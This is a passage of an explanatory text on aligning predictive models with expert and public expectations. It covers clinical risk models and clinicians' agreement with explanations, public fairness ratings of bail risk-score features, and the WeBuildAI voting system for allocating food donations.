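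Requiring during training that asthma never lower the risk would have much the same result. As with the reversed signs in credit scoring, asthma's effect would be about zero, and the model would attribute part of the difference to wheezing. A sign constraint can't make asthma raise the risk if nothing in the data supports it, so a clinician who wants a positive effect has to draw it.

Hand editing avoids this shift because the other curves stay fixed, but it can't remove any part of the asthma effect that the original training assigned to other features. If the model had given asthma a log-odds effect of −0.4 and wheezing one of −0.3, deleting the asthma curve would still leave a wheezing asthma patient's odds of death about a quarter too low. GAM Changer helps a user look for such features by listing those whose values differ most between the affected patients and everyone else. In this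 example, wheezing would stand out because 80% of asthma patients wheeze, compared with 16% of all patients.

### When doctors and data agree

Doctors' expectations don't always contradict the data. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) asked five clinicians how each feature should affect ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment. They kept the features for which a majority expected survival to rise or fall steadily, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This produced nine constraints, including that survival should never improve as age, tumour stage or PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) increases.

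A boosted-tree model trained on 68,345 patients without constraints had irregular curves for several of these features. Adding the constraints smoothed the curves and left the AUC at 0.77. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models predicted better than the unconstrained ones. Reversing all nine constraints made predictions significantly worse at every training size tested, so the directions the clinicians expected fitted the data, and the model's flexibility alone doesn't explain why their constraints didn't reduce performance.

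Vallon and colleagues then tested whether clinicians would recognise the model that followed these expectations. Six clinicians compared SHAP charts from a constrained and an unconstrained model for 216 patients in total, without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' SHAP values differed more, which the researchers see as first evidence that clinicians' feedback could guide training.

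The overall result is less encouraging, but the charts may partly explain it. Each chart showed only the five largest attributions for one patient, so it couldn't show whether a model was monotone. A clinician could probably have spotted the irregular curves more easily.

### Whether models and clinicians choose the same features

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, used records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia, to compare three kinds of explanation: the coefficients of a logistic regression, SHAP values, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. The models predicted either whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days or whether an adult inpatient would deteriorate within eight hours. Agreement between the explanations' top features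 was generally poor to moderate. However, the explanations didn't all describe the same model, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models.

For the children, senior health administrators suggested five predictors: previous inpatient stays, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status, and whether the stay lasted more than a day. All three explanations ranked previous inpatient stays first. Brankovic and colleagues report that the top five features included one of the administrators' predictors for the logistic regression and at least three for each of the other methods. For SHAP, this count seems to include near matches, such as length of stay, because only previous inpatient stays matches exactly. The logistic regression matched the administrators' list least, although Brankovic and colleagues say doctors trust that type of model most.

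For the adults, the top features broadly matched what experienced clinicians look for, such as consciousness, oxygen levels and blood pressure. Two of the three explanations also ranked the number of times staff had recorded vital signs highly. This resembles the asthma pattern, because staff presumably check patients more often when they are already worried. The number of checks may predict deterioration well under existing care, but its meaning would change if nurses began to rely on the model's alerts and checked less often.

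Brankovic and colleagues attribute the disagreements to missing information, errors in the records, and correlated features that different models use interchangeably. They also point out that training only minimises prediction error, so a model may miss relationships that matter clinically.

Other comparisons have found partial agreement. In *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), a clinician with more than 20 years of experience rated how relevant each feature was to the loss of a transplanted kidney. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the model's SHAP values, and the main disagreement was about white blood cell count. Only one clinician rated the features, so the comparison can't show whether another would have agreed with the model.

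In *Machine Learning for the Identification of Key Predictors to Bayley Outcomes*, Grđan Stevanović, Barišić and colleagues (2024) asked 20 paediatricians to rank 30 possible predictors of premature infants' development at the age of two. The paediatricians ranked resuscitation first for cognitive and motor development, but sepsis was the model's top predictor. The model's data covered only 64 infants, with a quarter in the test set, so the difference isn't strong evidence that the paediatricians were wrong. The comparison also uses the paediatricians' average ranks, which can hide disagreement among them.

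### Whether clinicians agree with each other

A hospital that wants to use "what doctors expect" as a target needs to know whether its doctors expect the same thing. The most direct test would be to have several clinicians rank the features independently and then measure how well their rankings agree. Recent studies come close, but they measure agreement about explanations rather than features.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years of experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 hospital episodes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.04 for the quality of the medical reasoning, 0.18 for how useful the explanation was for action, and −0.06 for faithfulness. The paper suggests that many pairs were nearly equal in quality,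 so the results depended on how readily each specialist declared a tie.

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) found much more agreement among ten clinicians who rated four ways of displaying an explanation. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.71. The clinicians liked charts of overall SHAP importance best and LIME least. Doctors can apparently agree that a chart is clear without agreeing on whether its content is right. Neither result shows whether doctors would rank the features similarly, so a hospital that wants to impose a ranking should first ask its own clinicians to rank the features separately.

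### Acceptance is not accuracy

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The system presented its result alone, with a SHAP display, or with a clinical explanation, and participants accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Acceptance also correlated with their trust, satisfaction and usability ratings.

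This result concerns whether doctors follow advice, regardless of whether it is right. If a system recommends blood for a patient who doesn't need it, a more persuasive explanation does more harm. Similarly, if the original asthma model had given a fluent clinical explanation of why an asthma patient could safely go home, it might have persuaded a doctor who would have questioned the predicted risk alone.

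Studies that measure the quality of decisions have mixed results. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly reduce the error further, and some did worse than with the predictions alone.

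HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in *Nature Medicine*, in which clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Explanations written by a language model increased users' confidence even when the model was wrong, and users often found vague explanations more convincing. By contrast, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which explanations of individual predictions increased both trust and diagnostic accuracy overall. The expert group that reviewed the study for the UK medicines regulator still worried that doctors would rely on the system too much.

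Doctors also tend to like explanations that confirm what they already think. In interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists strongly supported SHAP, and many said that its explanations fitted their experience. One said of the top-ranked feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Doctors can have good reason to find such a match reassuring, but a model can rank the expected feature first and still be wrong about the patient. Doctors may also doubt importance scores because they seem too simple, as Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) found in the interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians reported in *Clinicians' Voice*.

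### When to overrule the data

The argument for overruling the data is strong in the asthma case. The doctors could name the treatment that caused the pattern, they could confirm from the records that asthma patients had received it, and using the model as proposed would have taken it away. An expectation backed by such evidence can reveal an error that no accuracy test on the same data would.

The edits for age are harder to judge. The risk may really fall after 100, because people who live that long may be unusually resilient. Caruana and colleagues think the fall is more likely due to the small number of patients, and their error bars are consistent with a constant risk. They suggest that the jump near 86 may be an artefact of the model, or that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Smoothing the jump removes an implausible step, but it could also hide evidence of a real change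 in care, such as less treatment for the elderly, that a hospital would want to know about.

Experts can suppress true findings in this way because they notice surprising patterns and accept expected ones. Vallon and colleagues, who favour using clinical knowledge, acknowledge that this knowledge can miss patterns that only emerge from large amounts of data. In the Queensland readmission data, the number of different pathology tests was among the top three features in two of the three explanations, but it wasn't on the administrators' list. If the administrators had insisted on their own five predictors, they would have lost any information this feature contained.

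A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the unedited model for forecasting and editing a separate copy for admissions. Before changing the curves for chronic lung disease and chest pain, it could check whether those patients were treated earlier or more intensively than others who were equally ill. If they weren't, the low risk might be genuine. Raising it "to be safe" could then lead to unnecessary hospital stays, which Caruana and colleagues point out can themselves be dangerous, especially for patients with weak immune systems.

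## Criminal risk scores: public disagreement about which features are fair to use

In criminal justice, people object to some features even when they predict well, because they think a court shouldn't use them. Several US jurisdictions use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, to help judges decide who gets bail. Its questionnaire includes questions about the defendant's criminal record, but also about school grades, friends' arrests and whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal.

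### Ten features and 576 people

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 people in the United States whether it is fair to base bail decisions on each of ten kinds of information from the questionnaire. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A survey firm recruited the other 380 to resemble the US population.

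Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The table counts 1–3 as unfair, 4 as neutral and 5–7 as fair, and gives the results for the Mechanical Turk sample. If p is the share of answers in each of these three groups, the consensus score is

1 + (Σ p log p) / log 3.

It is 1 if everyone falls into the same group and 0 if people divide evenly among the three.

| Feature | Unfair | Neutral | Fair | Consensus |
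|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 7% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Stability of employment and housing | 29% | 9% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 44% | 10% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | 51% | 9% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 64% | 7% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 7% | 26% | 0.27 |
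| Social life and free time | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 8% | 21% | 0.29 |

Only the first two features had broad support. A majority considered five of the ten unfair, although none of them directly records race or gender. The more representative sample ranked the features similarly but agreed less about each one.

### Eight properties behind the judgements

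To find out why people disagreed, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had participants rate each feature on eight properties. They then fitted a single logistic regression that used each person's property ratings to predict whether that person would call a feature fair. An odds ratio above 1 means a higher rating for the property made a "fair" judgement more likely.

| Property of the feature | Odds ratio per extra point |
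|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The defendant can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

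If someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, a relevance rating one point higher would raise the probability of "fair" from 50% to 71%, while a rating one point higher for causing a breach of bail would raise it to only 56%. A court would create a vicious cycle, for example, if it jailed people for longer because their friends have criminal records, since this would give more people friends with records.

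The regression predicted 88% of fairness judgements correctly in the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% in the other. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time in the first sample, so knowing the properties greatly improves prediction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people infer fairness from a feature's properties in much the same way, and disagree mainly about which properties a feature has. Respondents disagreed most about whether a feature causes reoffending or results from membership of a protected group, with consensus on these questions below 0.5 for all ten features.

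### Disputes that evidence can settle

Suppose two people disagree about neighbourhood safety. One thinks living in a high-crime area makes a defendant more likely to reoffend, and the other thinks it makes no difference among people with similar records. A study comparing defendants with similar records from different neighbourhoods could show that one of the two people is wrong.

Suppose two people both believe that a defendant's neighbourhood raises the risk and that most defendants can't afford to move. One thinks a court should use any information that protects the public. The other thinks nobody should stay in jail because of where they live. They expect the same result from every study, so no result can count against either of them.

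Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that better data on the properties could resolve much of the disagreement. The 88% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because relevance, the strongest predictor, isn't purely factual. Someone may know that neighbourhood predicts reoffending and still call it irrelevant to bail because using it seems unjust. The relevance rating would then repeat the fairness judgement instead of explaining it. The researchers found that people gave similar property ratings when they weren't asked about fairness, but they could still have had it in mind.

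*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) extended the survey to child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid, as well as bail, with 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers in total. A model trained on answers about one domain predicted fairness judgements in the others with about 80% accuracy. Albach also replaced relevance with a more factual property, whether the feature increases the accuracy of decisions. With some exceptions, this property alone predicted fairness judgements better than any combination of the other seven properties. This result makes the factual explanation more plausible, although people who dislike a feature may also be reluctant to believe that it improves accuracy.

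A more direct test is to have everyone assume the same fact. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether it was fair to use each of nine features from the Broward County court records. The workers judged each feature three times: without further information, supposing that it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk score, and supposing that it made predictions more accurate.

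| Feature | Fair, no further information | Fair if it increases racial disparity | Fair if more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
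| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

Many people changed their minds when they assumed that a feature improved accuracy, but this didn't always bring them closer to agreement. The share who considered gender fair to use rose from 26% to 55%, and the share for race rose from 21% to 42%. Some people had apparently objected only because they doubted that the feature was useful. Others had a different reason, which could be another factual belief, for instance about vicious cycles, though for race an objection of principle seems more likely.

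Discussion may also reduce disagreement. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019), participants discussed such features in small groups, and those in more diverse groups agreed more with the majority vote. But Albach points out that there was still no consensus on several borderline features.

### Selecting features by approval

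The simplest way to use these judgements is to keep every feature that a majority approves, but the result depends on what people know when they vote. When people have no further information, a majority approves the six features about charges and past offences but not age, gender or race. If people assume that the features improve accuracy, a majority also approves age and gender.

A model may lack majority approval even if most people approve of each feature it uses. Suppose a model uses three features, and three people each object to a different one. Two of the three people approve of any given feature, but nobody approves of all three. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore scored each model by the share of people who approve of every feature it uses. They trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features.

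| Model | Accuracy | People who approve every feature |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 100% |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 95% |
| Most accurate model | 68.1% | 12% |

The most accurate model used prior offences, two counts of juvenile offences, age, gender and race. Replacing it with the model based only on prior offences would add about 51 wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. No model that excluded age, gender and race exceeded 64.5% accuracy, so any of them would make at least 36 more errors per 1,000 than the most accurate model. These errors include both people wrongly labelled as risky and people who reoffend after a low score, so their importance depends on how a court weighs the two kinds.

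In a larger study, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collected 200 workers' judgements of each feature and treated the choice as an optimisation problem. For a set of features S and a limit t, the task is to

maximise accuracy(S), subject to the share of people who object to anything in S being at most t.

Raising the limit t can remove features as well as add them. When t reached 0.55, age, which is unpopular but highly predictive, replaced several widely approved features about charges and juvenile offences in the best set.

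Testing every subset soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The researchers also studied records of police stops in New York, where 30 features allow more than a billion subsets. They used a fast approximation that relies on the overlap between objections. If someone already rejects a model because it uses gender, adding race doesn't lose that person's approval a second time. Where an exhaustive search was possible, the approximation came close to the best result.

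### Political views and personal experience

In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 people in the United States to rate the fairness of using eight of the court-record features. On average, ratings were 0.24 points higher for each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point between the extremes. The association was strongest for juvenile misdemeanours, at 0.41 points per step. In the regression's reference group, the estimated rating for that feature is 3.4 (unfair) for a very liberal person and 5.0 (fair) for a very conservative one.

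Yet the political groups ranked the features in almost the same order. Liberals and conservatives may therefore agree that race should be removed first and prior offences last, but disagree about how many features to remove. In the larger 2018 study, very liberal workers also reduced their ratings more than very conservative ones when a feature increased disparity.

The 48 or so respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They may have learned something at the hearing that other respondents didn't know, but they may also have differed beforehand. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend that oversight bodies include people with direct experience of the decisions. They also found weak associations with respondents' race and gender. These could easily be due to chance, since the analysis covered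 80 associations and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if none were real. Albach found few demographic differences either, but didn't examine political views.

A newer survey found a similar ranking. For *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 people in the United States which features a model of reoffending should use. Of these, 91.5% chose criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. The corresponding figures in 2016 were 95% for prior offences, 44% for age, 26% for gender and 21% for race. Because the question and the sample were different, the lower figure for race doesn't show that public opinion changed.

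### Turning a rating into a constraint

The most direct constraint requires the developer to exclude a feature from the model's inputs if too few people approve of it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) uses Nguyen and colleagues' results to suggest which features should be above a threshold for exclusion. Someone still has to set the threshold. In the 2018 survey, employment and housing would meet a requirement of 50% approval but not one of two thirds.

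A developer can also make exclusion a soft constraint. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, choose features that maximise

accuracy − weight × unfairness.

They measure unfairness statistically, but a developer could use the share of people who object instead.

A cap would let the model use a disputed feature up to a limit. For example, a court might require that substance abuse account for at most 10% of the total size of the attributions, averaged over defendants. A developer can't derive this limit from the finding that 68% of people consider substance abuse fair to use, because none of these surveys covered how much a feature should count. For the same reason, the higher approval for juvenile felonies than for misdemeanours doesn't establish that felonies should have the larger effect.

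*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) comes closer to a cap. It uses attributions to identify the features that make a model's process unfair to a group, and reports that two methods of correcting them also made outcomes fairer but slightly reduced performance. Checking attributions can reveal a problem that is not visible in outcomes, because, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out, two models with identical distributions of predictions may judge groups by different criteria. But the result depends on the attribution method, a limitation that *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also notes.

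A sign constraint would suit people who accept a feature only if it moves the score in one direction. In Nguyen and colleagues' survey, one participant defended a higher score for a younger defendant because the defendant might be less mature and had more years left to commit crimes. Someone else might think a court should treat youth as a reason for leniency. Both could answer that age is fair to use, so a developer who wants to set a sign also has to ask whether youth should raise or lower the score.

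### When another feature stands in

As with age and credit history at the bank, other features can stand in for one that a court excludes. Most people in the 2018 survey rejected neighbourhood safety but accepted stability of employment and housing. Suppose a court has records of these 1,000 defendants:

| | Defendants | Rearrested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime area, unstable job or housing | 400 | 200 | 50% |
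| High-crime area, stable | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Safer area, unstable job or housing | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Safer area, stable | 400 | 120 | 30% |

In these records, defendants from the same kind of area are rearrested at the same rate whether their lives are stable or unstable. A model that uses both features can learn this. If the developer excludes the neighbourhood, the model learns that instability raises the risk by 12 percentage points, because 230 of the 500 people with unstable lives were rearrested (46%), compared with 170 of the other 500 (34%).

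Defendants from high-crime areas now get an average estimate of 43.6%, compared with 36.4% for the others. The exclusion has reduced the gap from 20 points to about 7. It has also harmed the 100 people from safer areas with unstable jobs or housing, whose estimate rises from 30% to 46%. The people who approved of using stability presumably thought it was informative in its own right. In this model it only stands in for the feature they rejected, and a survey that asks about one feature at a time can't reveal that.

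*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment. When a linear model gave the sensitive attribute a weight of zero, it scored perfectly or almost perfectly on procedural fairness, but outcomes still differed between the two groups. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' two datasets, by contrast, models with high approval also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The approved features happened to correlate very little with race, and the researchers warn that this won't hold in general.

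The court could instead keep the neighbourhood in training and then enter the same one for everyone, as Grabowicz and colleagues proposed for protected attributes. Everyone in the example would then get the same estimate. The court would still have to collect the information that people didn't want it to use, so this method might satisfy someone who thinks it unfair to penalise defendants for where they live, but not someone who objects on grounds of privacy.

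### Who answered, and what they imagined

The study participants differ from the public, and even more from the people these models score. In the 2018 survey, 57% of the Mechanical Turk workers were liberal, compared with about 33% of the US population, and 51% had a degree, compared with 30%. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a bachelor's degree. Only three of the 100 workers in the 2016 study were Black, compared with 51% of the defendants in the court data, so its approval figures are almost no evidence of what Black Americans think. Few studies cover other countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place only in the United States and almost all the others in Western democracies.

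*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 80 participants in which the type of chart significantly changed how fair people thought a model was. A developer who collects fairness ratings to set a constraint should therefore test whether the ratings change when the information is displayed differently.

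People may also judge a feature differently in the abstract than in a particular case. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants also saw the defendants' ages, and 66 of the comments they wrote mentioned age. In 62% of those comments, the writer used age to defend the different labels, although only 35.5% of all participants thought a model should use age. Comments were optional, so the people who wrote them may not be typical, and seeing the ages didn't significantly change how often participants called the labels fair. But a court that excluded age because only a minority supported using it in the abstract might find that some of the same people want it considered when they compare two defendants.

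## Food donation: combining the priorities of four stakeholder groups

The bail surveys asked people which features a court should use, but not how much each feature should count. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked that question at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, and built one system from the conflicting answers. When a shop or caterer has surplus food, a dispatcher at the charity chooses an organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

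The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce this workload and distribute the food more fairly. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipients may need the food least.

In the earlier cases, a developer could measure how much accuracy a model lost by meeting an expectation. Here there was no correct answer to predict, and the charity didn't want to copy its past assignments, so the model had to be based on the stakeholders' priorities.

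### Participants and features

The study lasted a year and had 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together counted as one volunteer. Fifteen participants completed every individual session.

The features came from interviews that Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had conducted with the charity's stakeholders for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017). The researchers kept the eight that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

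- travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the donated food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers. But the measures of need describe neighbourhoods, so a pantry that serves poor people in a mixed-income area would look less needy than it is.

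### Learning one person's priorities

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two invented recipients and asked which should get a donation. The researchers then fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes that a person's judgement of a recipient x varies randomly around a score β·x, where β contains one weight per feature. With the amount of variation that Procaccia (2026), a co-author, uses in the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, the probability of choosing x over y is

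Φ(β · (x − y)),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1.5 for travel time, with poverty rates of 0 to 60% and travel times of 0 to 60 minutes both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recipient x has a poverty rate of 40% and is 30 minutes away, while y has a rate of 10% and is 10 minutes away. The rescaled differences are 0.5 for poverty and 0.33 for travel time. x therefore scores 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.5 higher than y, and the model gives x a 69% chance of being chosen. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the volunteer's actual answers most probable.

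Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear model predicted best, probably because each person had answered so few questions. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which the linear model can't represent because it gives size a single weight. A version that fitted curves could represent this preference, but it predicted slightly worse.

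In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to the features, tried them on a few new comparisons and adjusted them. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

In the third session, participants saw graphs of both models without knowing which was which. A researcher went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

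For the 14 people with results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of each person's answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which developed the voting approach, puts the accuracy in the food project at roughly 90%, but that is true of about half the participants. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while her written rule was right 80% of the time.

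People didn't always want the more accurate model. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles, and he trusted his rule more than his case-by-case choices. A staff member found that her written rule favoured poverty and income, while her choices favoured travel time because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model because she thought it was more practical. So one person can sincerely rank the same features in two ways, depending on how a researcher asks.

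### Where the groups disagreed

For most features, participants agreed on whether a higher value should count for or against a recipient. All of them favoured recipients in areas with more poverty and worse access to food. The main exception was size, since some participants favoured larger organisations and others smaller ones. Travel distance was among the top three features in every group's average model.

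The groups disagreed mostly about how much weight to give each feature. Staff gave travel time and the time since the last donation much more weight than anything else. Donors, recipients and volunteers weighted every feature roughly equally except size, which they weighted less.

Volunteers ranged from one who cared mainly about travel time to one who gave equal weight to recipients' needs, whereas staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. After seeing this, a staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained. The staff's earlier assumption was a factual belief about volunteers' expectations, so asking the volunteers was enough to correct it.

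### Who gets how many votes

The researchers asked participants how much influence each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on the group's role, and the researchers used the average of their answers. They divided each group's votes equally among its members' models.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model | Group's votes if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
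| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 | 13 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 26 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 26 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and know every part of it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, ranked donors last or joint last, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. As a result, one staff member's model counted as much as five recipients' models or eight donors' models.

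### A vote on one donation

For each donation, every model ranks all available recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The recipient with the highest total ranks first in the combined ranking.

Suppose a supermarket offers a carload of bread, and three recipients are open:

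- Pantry A is 5 minutes away, in an area with 10% poverty.
- Pantry B is 15 minutes away, in an area with 30% poverty.
- Pantry C is 35 minutes away, in an area with 50% poverty.

To keep the example short, suppose that all the models within a group agree.

| Group (votes) | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
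| Volunteers (19) | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors (11) | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

Pantry B is the first choice in only 19 of 100 votes, but it wins because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices had counted, Pantry A would have won with 46 votes.

The weights also affect the result. If all 23 models had one vote each, A would get 6 points, B 29 and C 34, so the bread would go to the poorest area, even though the participants' preferences about food would be the same.

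Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it tolerates errors in the individual models. Procaccia's informal summary of the theorem is that random errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart. In the example, if one volunteer's model wrongly put C above B, B would still win with about 116 points, but C would narrowly overtake A for second place. Because the theorem covers random errors, it gives less reassurance about an error that many models share, such as their inability to represent a preference for medium-sized organisations.

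### What the dispatcher sees

The system recommends twelve recipients, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. For each recipient, the screen shows its Borda score beside the highest possible score, along with each group's average ranking of it. Pantry B's score would appear as 119 out of 200. A dispatcher could also see that staff would have preferred A and that every other group put A last.

The screen also highlights any feature on which a recipient is in the top 10%, such as a very high poverty rate. This describes the recipient accurately but may not explain the vote, because the poverty rate would be highlighted even if most models had given poverty almost no weight. A group's average rank can also mislead, because a recipient that half the volunteers rank first and half rank last has the same average as one they all rank in the middle.

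Participants liked seeing the groups' rankings. The top twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven people asked to see the first choices as well. One staff member said she might use the rankings to choose between two similar recipients.

### How outvoted participants reacted

Most participants accepted the differences between the groups, and three were pleased by them. A woman from a recipient organisation, who cared a lot about travel time, described her own model as more businesslike and the others as more altruistic.

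One volunteer was less happy. She saw that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the charity less because she inferred that its staff held different principles from hers. She also doubted that everyone else had put as much effort into their models as she had. She was glad the screen showed the disagreement and hoped this would lead staff to reconsider.

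All the participants said that being included improved their view of the algorithm's fairness and of the charity. This evidence is limited because the participants had volunteered, most had stayed for a year, and their interviewers had built the system. No comparison group received the same recommendations without taking part.

### Comparison with past assignments

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

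| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in clients' area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Lack of food access (0 = normal access, 2 = extremely low) | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |

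The algorithm did better on both distance and need, so the old assignments had been worse than necessary on both. Lee and colleagues attribute the skew partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of recipients they had used recently. An algorithm that considers all 380 eligible organisations avoids this whatever its weights.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that participation produced the gains. A rule written by the staff alone, or one that gave every model an equal vote, might have done as well, but Lee and colleagues didn't test either. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did. The simulation also applied some real constraints, such as opening hours and the types of food a recipient accepts, but not all of them. For example, a dispatcher may have passed over a nearby pantry because its fridge was full.

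### A few people speaking for each group

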